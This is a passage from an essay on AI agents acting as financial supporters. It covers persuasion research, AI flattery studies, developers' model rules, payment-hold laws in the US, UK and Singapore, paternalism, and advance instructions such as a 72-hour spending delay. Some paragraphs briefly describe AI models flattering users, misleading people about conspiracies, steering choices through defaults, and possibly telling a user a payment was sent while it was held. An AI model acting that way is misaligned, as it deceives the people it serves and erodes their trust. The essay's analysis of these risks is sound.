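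Slow, hidden persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

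A financial agent is in a stronger position to influence its user than that chatbot. Money comes up every day, and Ruth may have to go through the agent to make a payment, so it can argue with her whenever she gives an instruction. It can also influence her choices without changing her beliefs if it can choose which account she sees first. The experiment suggests that months of hints about savings would have little effect, but it didn't test default settings or the order of a list.

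Ruth may also resist an agent less than she would her sister. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing with something whose position they believed was fixed. Few people have strong feelings about when to exercise, and Ruth may argue harder over $9,000. Still, an agent could make clear that she can change its plan, for instance by asking her what it got wrong.

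Flattery is the opposite danger. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. A company that trains its agent on customer satisfaction could therefore end up with one that simply agrees with Ruth about the roofer. The CMA also warns that people who delegate for a long time may become worse at spotting an agent's errors. It has not measured this effect, but it is plausible because Ruth will get little practice at reading bank statements once the agent does it for her.

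Evidence supports some safeguards. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI. The AI could raise their belief in the theory about as readily as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to mislead. A financial agent needs more than accuracy, however. It could truthfully tell Luis that the longer car loan has the lower monthly payment, and he could choose it for that reason without hearing that it costs him $1,700 more.

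Telling people what the AI is trying to do also helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy questions, chosen because AI had proved persuasive on them before. A simple label had little effect, but when people saw beforehand that the chatbot intended to persuade them, along with its exact instructions, it persuaded them less on all 60 questions. Luis could get the same kind of notice: "This lender pays us $300 if you borrow from it, and our instructions are to show it first." Few companies would disclose this voluntarily, which is a good argument for requiring them to.

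Persuasion can still be acceptable despite these results. If an agent gives Ruth five accurate reasons to doubt the emailed bank details and she decides to ring the roofer, it has changed her mind in the way a good supporter should. The influence would become undue if the agent invented a reason, kept repeating its reasons after she had answered them, or hid that its provider would lose money if she paid.

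### Predicting what a person would want

Sometimes a supporter has to work out what a person wants without a clear answer from them. Researchers have studied this mostly in hospitals, where relatives often have to guess which treatment an unconscious patient would choose. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed the studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other stand-ins predicted patients' choices correctly only 68% of the time.

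In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's choice from what similar people say they would want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a more personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own writings, medical records and past choices. Both were proposals, and no hospital was using either to decide anyone's treatment.

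Language models can imitate people fairly well in surveys. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a model and had it answer a standard social survey as each person would. The model matched about 69% of their answers, while the participants matched about 81% of their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. The model was noticeably worse at predicting their choices in games involving money.

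Even a much better predictor would face objections. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that facts about similar people are the wrong kind of evidence about an individual. If 80% of widows of Ruth's age and income keep their savings in fixed-term deposits, a deposit is a good guess at what she would choose, but she could fairly complain that nobody had considered her individually. Quinn gives the example of lending models in which correct capitalisation in an application predicted better repayment, which could count against applicants whose disability affects their writing. A model trained on Ruth's own records avoids some of this, but it would have missed her bingo.

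The main objection to prediction is that the agent can usually ask Ruth what she wants. If she stops paying the church its $50, the agent could predict that she still wants to give it and send the money, or it could ask whether she meant to stop. Asking takes ten seconds, and she may answer that she stopped because she has a low opinion of the new minister. Consumer Reports' proposed standard would forbid a product from expanding its own authority based on inferences from a user's behaviour or preferences, which is the right rule for anyone who can still be asked.

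Predicting what Ruth would want is easier to justify when she can no longer answer, and an agent has one advantage over her relatives here, because Ruth can test it in advance. While she still makes her own decisions, it could record a guess before each one and compare it with what she does. Her family should check how well it predicts the decisions that aren't routine. If 185 of 200 decisions were utility bills, the agent could get 190 right overall but only five of the other fifteen, and its opinion on selling her house would then deserve very little weight. However accurate the agent is, whoever interprets her wishes should see the evidence, such as thirty years of gifts to the church, and treat the agent's conclusion as one opinion about it.

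### What the developers tell their models

Two leading developers have published rules relevant to whether an AI agent can serve as a supporter. One is Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. If someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. It should not flatter people or encourage reliance on it that they would not endorse on reflection. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, regardless of what the business deploying it wants, so that they can look elsewhere, but it need not say why.

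The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a similar rule. If a user's plan seems to conflict with their longer-term goals, the model should say so briefly and then respect their decision. The document also forbids models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as an aim of their own. Under that rule, another business could still build a shopping agent on the model and have it promote particular products.

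Both documents describe something close to Elena's job. She says once that the cheaper car might be wiser, then helps Luis with the one he wants. But Luis can't enforce either document, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The documents are also vague about fraud. A payment to a fake roofer harms Ruth but also enriches a criminal, so a model could treat her instruction either as a personal risk she is entitled to take or as a crime it should not assist.

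Anthropic's constitution also states a preference for Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic steps on its own initiative. In most cases this favours declining to carry out a user's decision over overriding it, although both have the same effect for a user who has no other way to pay.

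## Laws that delay or block a capable adult's payments

Neither developer can give its agent legal authority over Ruth's bank account, but several countries let brokers, banks or the police interrupt the payments of adults whom no court has found incapable. These laws depend mainly on whether somebody is cheating the customer, so Ruth's $9,000 could be put on hold even if she passed every capacity test.

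### Holds and trusted contacts in the United States

FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, has let them hold suspicious withdrawals since 2018. The current terms are in Rule 2165, as amended in FINRA's *Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* (2022). If Ruth's $9,000 were in a brokerage account, the firm could hold the payment to Harlow Roofing if it reasonably believed that someone had exploited her financially, was doing so or would try to. Exploitation includes getting control of a person's money by deception, intimidation or undue influence, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's guide, *FINRA's Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. Using a copied letterhead to get Ruth's money would therefore count as exploitation.

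The firm itself decides whether to place a hold. Within two business days it must tell everyone authorised to use the account, along with Ruth's trusted contact, but it may leave out anyone it suspects of taking part. The hold lasts up to fifteen business days, and ten more if the firm's internal review supports the suspicion. According to the SEC (2022), the US securities regulator, a 2022 amendment allows another thirty if the firm has reported the matter to a state agency or a court. JD Supra (2022), a legal news site, puts the total at 55 business days, or eleven weeks. By then a genuine roofer would have taken another job. The rule has no appeal procedure, so Ruth would have to complain to the firm or FINRA, or persuade a court or state agency to end the hold.

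The trusted contact comes from a companion rule, Rule 4512. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11*, firms must make reasonable efforts to get the name and contact details of a trusted contact for each customer's account. Ruth can name her sister or choose not to name anyone. If she names her sister, her sister gets no power over the account, but the firm may call her sister to ask whether Ruth is well, whether anyone holds a power of attorney, or whether her sister knows about this roofer. Her sister can then call Ruth.

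This works like the message an AI agent might send to a chosen contact, and its great advantage is that Ruth agrees to it beforehand. But her choice can go out of date, since a friend she named ten years ago may have died. An agent could at least ask her every year whether the name is still right.

FINRA's rules cover brokers, but Ruth's savings are in a bank, so state law applies. Texas has let banks hold transactions since 2017 if they suspect that someone is exploiting a customer who is at least 65 or has a disability. The hold lasts ten business days, plus up to thirty more if a government agency asks. A Florida law in force since 2025 allows fifteen, plus up to thirty more.

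Luis comes under the Texas law at 26 because of his disability. If a clerk thought the car dealer was cheating him, the bank could hold his payment for two weeks, but the law would not let it hold the payment of a workmate without a disability who was buying the same car. These laws apply to people by status, as the old capacity laws did, although people outside the protected groups are scammed too. In Singapore, 64.4% of scam victims in the first half of 2026 were under 50 and 14.4% were 65 or over, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Victims aged 65 or over lost the most on average, S$42,347 each. That is a reason to watch large payments closely, which a bank can do without asking customers their age.

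### Britain's four-day delay

The British power protects customers of any age. Normally a bank must get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* have allowed it to take until the end of the fourth business day after the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer brought about the payment through fraud or dishonesty. By the end of the next business day, the bank must establish those grounds and tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful. It may use the extra time only to make enquiries. If Ruth lived in Leeds and ordered her payment on a Monday, the bank would have to decide by Friday.

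The government hoped the extra days would let banks "break the spell" of the fraudster, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). A bank that delays a payment owes the customer any resulting interest or charges, such as a late fee on a credit card, but it doesn't owe Ruth anything if the roofer's discount expires on Wednesday. The power covers only sterling transfers within the UK, so a fraudster can avoid it by asking for a card payment or a transfer abroad.

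The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British payment firms, states in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that a payment is not suspicious merely because it is unusual, though an unusual payment may justify a first question. The FCA also accepts that banks may use the delay to talk the customer out of paying. Banks had pointed out that if they refused the payment, a customer who trusted the fraudster could send the money through another bank.

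Ruth has no special right of appeal. She could complain to her bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes with financial firms, but the four days would end long before it replied, so the deadline protects her more than a complaint would.

A delay could also lead some AI agents to misinform their users. An app can start a payment from a customer's bank account through open banking, but the FCA declined to make banks tell the app when they delay the payment. An agent that paid the roofer this way might tell Ruth on Tuesday that the money had been sent while her bank was still holding it.

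### Singapore's restriction orders

According to The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024), Singapore wrote its law for people who insist, despite the evidence, that nobody is scamming them. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reported that a minister cited one such person, a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover. A four-day delay would probably not have changed her mind.

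The *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (LawPlayer, 2025) lets a police officer send a *restriction order* to one or more banks. The officer must have reason to believe that a scam victim will send money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow on a scammer's behalf. The order must also be necessary to protect the victim, given how long the police, relatives or charities need to reduce the risk. Police weigh whether the person has already paid the scammer and is still in contact with them, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025).

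The banks named in the order may not let the person transfer money, withdraw cash or use credit. The order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, by up to 30 days each time. The person can ask the police to allow a particular payment, or appeal to the Commissioner of Police, who may decide without a hearing and whose decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal. The act never requires a judge's approval, although the order, while it lasts, takes away nearly as much control as a full conservatorship.

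| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Longest interruption | Who is told | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or over, or impaired | Brokerage firm | 55 business days | Account holders and trusted contact | Complaint, state agency or court |
| Texas bank law | Suspected exploitation of a customer who is 65 or over, or disabled | Bank | 40 business days, unless a court extends it | State protective services, and sometimes a relative | Court |
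| UK payment rules | Reasonable grounds to suspect another person's fraud or dishonesty | Bank | End of fourth business day after the order | Payer | Complaint, then ombudsman |
| Singapore's 2025 act | Reason to believe a scam victim will pay or borrow for a scammer | Police officer | About 180 days | Banks and account holder | Commissioner of Police |

Under a bill before Singapore's parliament in September 2026, the police would also be able to disable accounts they suspect scammers are using. Goh (2026) explained in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that an order would last up to 30 days and could be extended once. This approach is kinder to the victim because, if the police disable the account that Ruth is about to pay into, she can still use her own, and any mistake harms the person they suspect.

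### How often anyone uses these powers

Singapore's framework for restriction orders came into force on 1 July 2025 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025 in force*). By 15 February 2026 the police had issued twelve orders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer. Two had expired after all five extensions, and nine were still in force. The ministry didn't report how much money the orders saved, or whether the two people whose orders expired went on to pay.

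Ten of the twelve had asked the Singapore police for access to money for daily expenses, and the police had agreed each time. The ministry had considered less restrictive orders, such as a limit on transfers, but gave these low priority because the banks said they would have to change their systems significantly.

Persuasion seems to prevent far more losses than the orders do. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police recorded 16,821 scams with losses of S$410.6 million, and in 80.8% of them the victims made the transfers themselves. The police and their partners also helped people avoid at least S$127.1 million in losses by contacting them during a scam. That figure depends on a guess about how much each person would have sent, but a dozen orders can't account for much of it.

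Britain has no official count of delayed payments. Before the power took effect, the Treasury predicted a net benefit of about £115 million over ten years, with a range from £38 million to £231 million. The FCA planned to ask banks to provide figures voluntarily. UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade body, reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. That figure covers only unauthorised payments, such as those made with a stolen card, so it doesn't measure the effect of holding payments like Ruth's.

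No US agency seems to publish a regular count of holds either. FINRA reviewed its rules for older customers and called them helpful and effective, but it based its proposals for longer holds on feedback, and firms that use holds have little reason to object to them. Losses are large enough to justify better records. Americans reported more than $20 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to bank examiner Raja Qasim in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*.

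The best evidence on wrongly held payments comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator. An APP, or authorised push payment, is a transfer that the customer orders. The study mainly assessed a refund rule, and the delay power was outside its remit, but Frontier Economics also asked how much inconvenience banks' fraud controls cause. The banks supplied no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine, though one said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before".

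Other banks said their systems had improved and now stopped fewer genuine payments. A consumer organisation described how freezes harmed a woman who could hardly leave home and relied on online banking. Firms worried about businesses that couldn't pay their staff on time. The ombudsman had received relatively few complaints about delays, which is mildly reassuring, although many people probably don't complain when a payment arrives a few days late.

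### Experiments with warnings and waiting

Warnings can work, even for people who have already fallen for a scam. In an experiment by Susanne Scheibe and colleagues, published in 2014, volunteers phoned previous victims of telephone fraud and warned some of them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, another caller tried a mock scam on the victims. Those who had been warned were less likely to accept, even if the warning had described a different scam. But these warnings came before the scammer called, whereas a bank's warning usually comes after the victim has begun to trust the scammer, who may well have predicted it ("your bank will try to stop you").

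People also stop reading warnings they see often. Anthony Vance and colleagues had participants install phone apps over three weeks and showed them warnings about risky ones. By the end, participants whose warnings always looked the same obeyed them about 55% of the time, compared with 76% for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. One firm told Frontier Economics that some British open-banking payments take a customer through six to sixteen screens. Few people will read the twelfth as carefully as the first. If an AI agent warned Ruth about her water bill, she would have less attention left for a warning about the roofer.

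A conversation with a trained person may protect customers better. In a trial by AARP and Virginia Tech, bank staff who took a course on exploitation saved customers sixteen times as much money as staff who hadn't. The staff reported these savings themselves, so part of the difference may come from trained staff noticing and recording more cases.

Evidence on waiting is less direct. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players who answered immediately accepted fewer than 20% of low offers, while those who waited about ten minutes accepted 60% to 80%, presumably because they were no longer angry. A short delay could similarly help someone whom a caller has frightened into moving savings to a "safe account".

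A short hold should help less with a romance scam, because affection that has grown over months won't fade in a few days, and the scammer can keep writing to the victim during the hold. Victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what has happened, according to UK Finance.

Giving people time also achieves little if they have to cancel on their own initiative. US law lets customers cancel some doorstep sales within three days, but when the legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers, most said customers rarely or never cancelled. A hold during which the bank rings the customer is more promising. None of these experiments delayed a real payment, though. A bank could test holds by randomly delaying some moderately suspicious payments for one day and others for four, then counting how many customers changed their minds and how many payments were genuine.

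### Deceived or merely unwise

The philosophical case for interrupting a payment goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill argues that the official may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

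A payment to a fake roofer fits this pattern. Ruth wants a new roof and doesn't want to give $9,000 to a stranger with a copied letterhead. A deceived person doesn't want the transaction as it really is, so stopping it helps them get what they want. But if Harlow Roofing is genuine and charges twice the going rate, and Ruth knows this and likes the roofer, she does want the transaction as it is. The payment is unwise, but she has a right to make it.

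Mill's bridge example justifies less intervention than people often suppose. He says that if the bridge only might fall, the official should warn the man and let him decide whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, delirious people and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect. Banks rarely know that a payment is fraudulent, and software nearly always has time to warn the customer. By Mill's reasoning, most suspicious payments call for only a warning, unless someone on the phone is keeping the customer in a panic.

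The American philosopher Joel Feinberg allowed somewhat more in *Harm to Self* (1986). He accepted *soft paternalism*, under which the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially involuntary, for instance because they were deceived, or while it finds out whether the choice is voluntary. He rejected *hard paternalism*, which would also protect competent adults from choices they make voluntarily and with full information. Britain's four-day delay is a clear example of soft paternalism, because the bank must have grounds to suspect fraud and may use the time only to find out more.

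Soft paternalism could still justify a lot of interference, because many choices rest on false beliefs. People buy lottery tickets, useless vitamins and funds that have never beaten the market. If every mistake made a choice involuntary, a bank could block much of its customers' spending. The British rule avoids this by requiring fraud or dishonesty by someone else. Applying that rule still takes judgment, since a roofer who falsely claims to be the best in the county is also dishonest. A lie about who receives the money or whether the customer will get a roof matters much more.

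### When the victim has heard the evidence

Suppose Ruth has spent eight months writing to Martin, who says he is an engineer on an oil rig and needs $9,000 to fly home. Her bank shows her that his photographs belong to a dentist in Portugal and that four other women have sent money to the same account. Ruth understands all this and still wants to pay. Her reason for paying determines whether she is deceived or making an unwise choice.

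Ruth may say that the bank is wrong and Martin is real. In a 1971 essay, Feinberg discusses a man who asks his doctor for a drug and refuses to believe that it will hurt him. Feinberg thinks the state may side with the doctor, because the man wants a harmless drug and this one isn't harmless. By the same reasoning, Ruth is still deceived if she hears the evidence but doesn't believe it. Her choice isn't voluntary, because she wants to bring Martin home and he doesn't exist.

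Or Ruth may say that Martin is probably a fraud, but that she would always regret leaving him there if he were real. She now sees the risk and accepts it. It is a terrible gamble, but only she can say how much a small chance of his being real matters to her, and on Mill's view the bank should let her pay.

She may say that she knows Martin is a scammer, and that nobody else writes to her. In that case she is knowingly paying a ruinous price for company, and soft paternalism gives no reason to stop her. A state could still object that her money will help a criminal cheat other people, but it should then say that it is acting to protect them. But if Martin is threatening to send private photographs to her family, her choice is involuntary, however well she understands it.

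A bank could separate most of these cases by asking, "If Martin turned out not to exist, would you still want to send the money?" If Ruth says no, she and the bank disagree only about whether Martin exists. Singapore's act does not require the police to ask this. An officer may restrict her account if she is likely to pay a scammer and needs protection, whatever she believes about him. The act therefore permits hard paternalism, although legislators had in mind victims who do not believe they are being scammed.

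The disbelieving victim is the hardest case for Feinberg's view. If her mistake justifies the block, the block could last as long as she is mistaken, perhaps for the rest of her life. Yet banks and police officers can be wrong too, and Martin might exist. An adult who has seen all the evidence, talked it over with people she trusts and had time to think has some claim to act on her own reading of it. Singapore's limit of about 180 days is therefore a sensible compromise, though a judge should review an order well before then.

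### Who pays for fraud

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised payment scams, up to £85,000 a claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. Banks had returned £243 million by the end of 2025, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud victims get £243 million back*. The regulator also reported that customers had made 438,000 claims within the scheme's scope by the spring of 2026, and that just over 301,000 of them qualified for a refund.

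This gives banks a strong reason to stop payments. Suppose Ruth, in Leeds, sends £9,000. If the payment is a scam that qualifies, her bank loses about £4,500. Say that holding a genuine payment costs the bank £20 in staff time and annoyance, and that a hold always stops a scam. The bank then saves money by holding any payment whose chance of being a scam is above

20 ÷ (20 + 4,500) ≈ 0.44%

At that threshold, it would hold about 225 genuine payments for every scam it stopped. The regulations don't allow a four-day delay on a suspicion that weak. But even without that power, the bank can question Ruth at length or hold her money until the end of the next business day.

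The incentive seems to have changed what banks do. One told Frontier Economics that the refund rule was the main reason for its investment in fraud controls. After the rule took effect, losses to these scams were about 21% (£73 million a year) lower than in 2023, and they fell most at the banks that had been worst affected. Frontier's study had no comparison group, because the rule applied to every bank at once. UK Finance objects that the study undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims often report late. Some fraud may also have moved to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover and where losses rose by £39 million a year.

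Frontier Economics compares the £73 million with £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs to banks and concludes that the policy is worth having. That is probably right, but the comparison leaves out the effect on customers whose genuine payments the banks delayed, because the banks supplied no usable figures.

Banks also have a stronger incentive to stop payments by vulnerable customers. A bank can refuse a refund to a customer who was grossly careless, but not if the customer's vulnerability played a part. This rule is humane, but it means banks can expect to pay more in refunds to vulnerable customers. One firm told the researchers that it concentrated its checks on people likely to fall for scams, including elderly customers with large balances.

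In the United States, by contrast, if a lie persuades Ruth to send a transfer herself, federal law generally doesn't make her bank refund it, so the bank loses little by letting the transfer through. State laws protect banks from lawsuits over holds made in good faith, but they rarely give banks a financial reason to place one.

An AI company that had to refund scams would have the same incentive as British banks to hold genuine payments. One remedy is to make firms pay for holding genuine payments as well as for missing scams. If Ruth's bank owed her £50 whenever it held a genuine payment, its threshold for holding one would rise from a 0.44% chance of a scam to about 1.5%, and it would hold about 65 genuine payments for each scam. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to open a consultation on its scam policies in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). It could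 start by requiring banks to report how many of the payments they hold turn out to be genuine.

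## Letting an agent refuse by prior agreement

When a bank or a police officer holds a payment, the customer usually has no say. But a person could arrange a hold for herself by telling an AI agent beforehand which of her later instructions it should delay. This is an *advance instruction*, a direction a person gives now about how others should treat her later choices.

The best-known example comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes how he stops his crew's ears with wax and tells them to tie him to the mast, so that he can't get free even if he begs. The plan works because he knows what will change his mind and roughly how long the danger will last. But the wax would also keep the crew from hearing him shout that the ship is heading for a rock. Similarly,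 an agent that ignores its user's pleas may also ignore her good reasons for changing the plan.

### Existing ways to bind oneself

Gamblers use advance instructions more than almost anyone. In *self-exclusion*, a person asks gambling companies to refuse their bets. Australia's national register, BetStop, covers every licensed online and phone betting company in the country, and people can exclude themselves for anywhere from three months to life. By 30 June 2026, 65,430 people had joined, according to *BetStop* (2026), a set of statistics from ACMA, the Australian communications regulator. Of these, 25,155 chose a lifetime ban and 11,784 chose the three-month minimum.

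A *bank gambling block* works on payments instead. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London explain that the bank refuses transactions carrying the code 7995, which identifies the merchant as a gambling business. According to Bond's *Three ways firms can improve the Bank Gambling Block* (2025), 81% of British firms offered a block by 2024. Monzo, an app-based bank, lets customers choose a waiting period of 24 hours to 364 days before they can switch theirs off. This is probably the closest existing product to an agent that refuses by prior agreement.

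Customers can't always get the restriction they want. A New Zealander called Bobby asked his bank to stop him from ordering new debit cards, because he used them to gamble. The bank's systems couldn't do it, so he moved to a bank that could and claimed half his recent losses from the first bank. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank acted reasonably in response to request for help with gambling addiction* (2026) explains that he lost because the bank had no duty to agree to the restriction, although he had the right to ask for it.

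In psychiatry, a *self-binding directive* lets someone consent in advance to compulsory treatment during a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient signs the directive with a member of the treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham et al., 2023) reports that Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008.

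A durable power of attorney can also take effect when a stated event happens, usually the signer's loss of capacity. American lawyers call this a *springing* power. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model for US states, lets the signer name the person who will decide whether the event has happened. If the event is incapacity and nobody named is able to decide, a doctor or psychologist can. A springing power gives someone else authority over the signer's money, but it doesn't by itself stop her from spending it.

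### What the trials found

The best evidence about money comes from a savings account in the Philippines. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes the account, called SEED, which the researchers designed with a rural bank. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had set. SEED paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction on withdrawals was the only reason to choose it. Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area if they brought documents, but nobody did so in the first six months.

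The researchers randomly divided 1,777 current and former clients into three groups. The bank offered one group the SEED account, another group got a visit encouraging ordinary saving, and a control group got neither. Of the 710 people offered SEED, 202 (28.4%) accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the SEED group than in the control group, a difference equal to about 81% of what people had saved at the start.

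That result is uncertain. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the offer had no effect, and the gap between the SEED group and the people who only got a visit could easily be chance. Half the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The evidence is firmer that the offer led more people to save. People in the SEED group were ten percentage points more likely than the control group to have increased their savings at all, and nearly six points more likely than those who got a visit. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary by a network of researchers who run such trials, estimates that the account helped about 10% of the group to save more. Those it helped seem not to have resented the lock, since 109 clients left the money where it was when 110 of the accounts with a date matured.

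Another Philippine experiment had worse results. Clients chose their own deposit schedule and their own penalty for missing deposits (John 2018, *When Commitment Fails*). Hofmann writes in a World Bank blog post on the experiment, also titled *When commitment fails*, that anyone who fell three deposits behind lost the account and paid the penalty. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. John suspects that they chose penalties too small to make them keep depositing. People can therefore be poor judges of the rule they need, and an agent that only makes them wait when they break their rule is safer than one that fines them.

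Evidence on gambling blocks is weaker. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,701 Danske Bank customers who had spent at least £150 on gambling in 30 days. Some got one of two messages about the bank's blocks and spending limits, and the rest got none. Although 64% of recipients opened the message, only about 1% of each group set up a block or limit, and gambling deposits did not fall significantly over the next eleven weeks. The trial tested advertisements for blocks, so it doesn't show whether the blocks work, but it suggests that few people will restrict their own spending because an app tells them they can.

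Figures from people who do switch a block on are hard to interpret. The Irish bank PTSB (2026) reports that over 6,000 customers had activated its block since July 2025 and that 74% had kept it, but it has no comparison group. Finextra's *Researchers use bank data to understand how to reduce gambling related harm* describes an older study, which found that Monzo customers' daily gambling spending tripled in the week before they turned the block on. Spending would probably fall after such a week even without a block, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes even an ineffective block look effective.

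Blocks may work better alongside other help. TalkBanStop, a British scheme, combines a helpline with self-exclusion and software that blocks gambling sites. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) found that 68% of people in a 55-person online session thought using more than one of these made it "much easier" to cut down. GamCare runs the helpline. The participants were mainly users of the blocking software, so people who gave up early were probably missing.

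Determined people get round most of these barriers. About a third of people in one self-exclusion scheme returned to a venue they had banned themselves from, according to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review. Others use offshore sites, cryptocurrency or a second bank account.

### Denise's 72-hour rule

Suppose Denise, a 41-year-old teacher, has bipolar disorder. During a manic episode two years ago she spent $14,000 in three weeks, of which $11,500 went on four large purchases, including a market stall she never opened. She was sleeping about three hours a night. She is well now, and doesn't want anyone to take over her money. With her friend Graham and her psychiatric nurse, she writes this instruction for her AI agent:

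1. Trigger. The rule applies when two signs appear within the same seven days. Denise has spent more than three times her usual weekly amount on things other than bills and groceries, and she has given the agent instructions between midnight and 5 a.m. on at least three nights.
2. Evidence. The agent may use only her account records and the times of her instructions. It may not search her messages for signs of mania or draw conclusions from her tone.
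3. Time limit. The agent delays any purchase above $2,000 for 72 hours, once. It adds together purchases from the same seller, so that four payments of $1,700 don't slip through. Rent, tax and medical bills are exempt. When the time is up, it asks Denise whether she still wants the purchase and pays if she says yes. The whole instruction expires after a year unless she renews it.
4. Contact. The agent calls Graham, though not before 8 a.m., tells him that a delay has started and asks him to ring Denise. It doesn't tell him what she is buying or how much money she has. Graham can end the delay early but can't extend it.
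5. Record. The agent logs the purchase, the figures behind each sign, the time it told Denise, the call to Graham and what happened in the end. Denise can read all of this at any time.
6. Cancelling. Denise can cancel the instruction whenever she likes, for any reason. The cancellation takes effect after 72 hours, or immediately if Graham agrees.

Before Denise signs, the agent can test the rule against her last three years of records. Suppose it would have applied six times, twice during episodes and four times when she was well, such as the month she moved house. In those four periods she bought only one thing for more than $2,000, a sofa, so the false alarms would have delayed one purchase by three days. If the test had shown a dozen delayed purchases, she could have made the warning signs stricter.

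Suppose that at 11:40 p.m. on a Thursday in May, she tells the agent to buy a $6,800 pottery kiln. Her usual weekly spending on extras is $180, so the threshold is $540. This week she has spent $1,310 and given the agent instructions after midnight on four nights. The agent replies, "In March you asked me to wait 72 hours when these two signs appear. I'll ask you again at 11:40 on Sunday night. Graham can release the payment sooner." It shows her both figures.

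Graham rings on Friday morning. If Denise has been up late marking exams and has just bought wedding presents for two colleagues, he can release the payment before lunch. If she is talking very fast about opening a chain of studios, he can go round, make her dinner and suggest that she ring her nurse. If she still wants the kiln on Sunday night, the agent buys it, even if Graham is sure she is ill. The rule gives her three days and a friend's company, which may not be enough in an episode that lasts for weeks.

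Denise may also buy the kiln herself instead of waiting, if she can use her own card on the seller's website, because the agent has only declined to buy it for her. To prevent this, she would need her bank to apply the same rule to all her cards, and it might refuse, as Bobby's did. If it agreed, the arrangement would override her for up to 72 hours. Denise has to decide while she is well whether she wants only the agent to refuse or her bank to block her cards too, and the agent should explain the difference before she signs.

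### Why the earlier Denise should count

On Friday morning Denise tells the agent to ignore what she wrote in March. Both instructions come from her, and the later one normally takes precedence. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that it always must, because whoever can bind can also release, so a person "bound to himself only is not bound".

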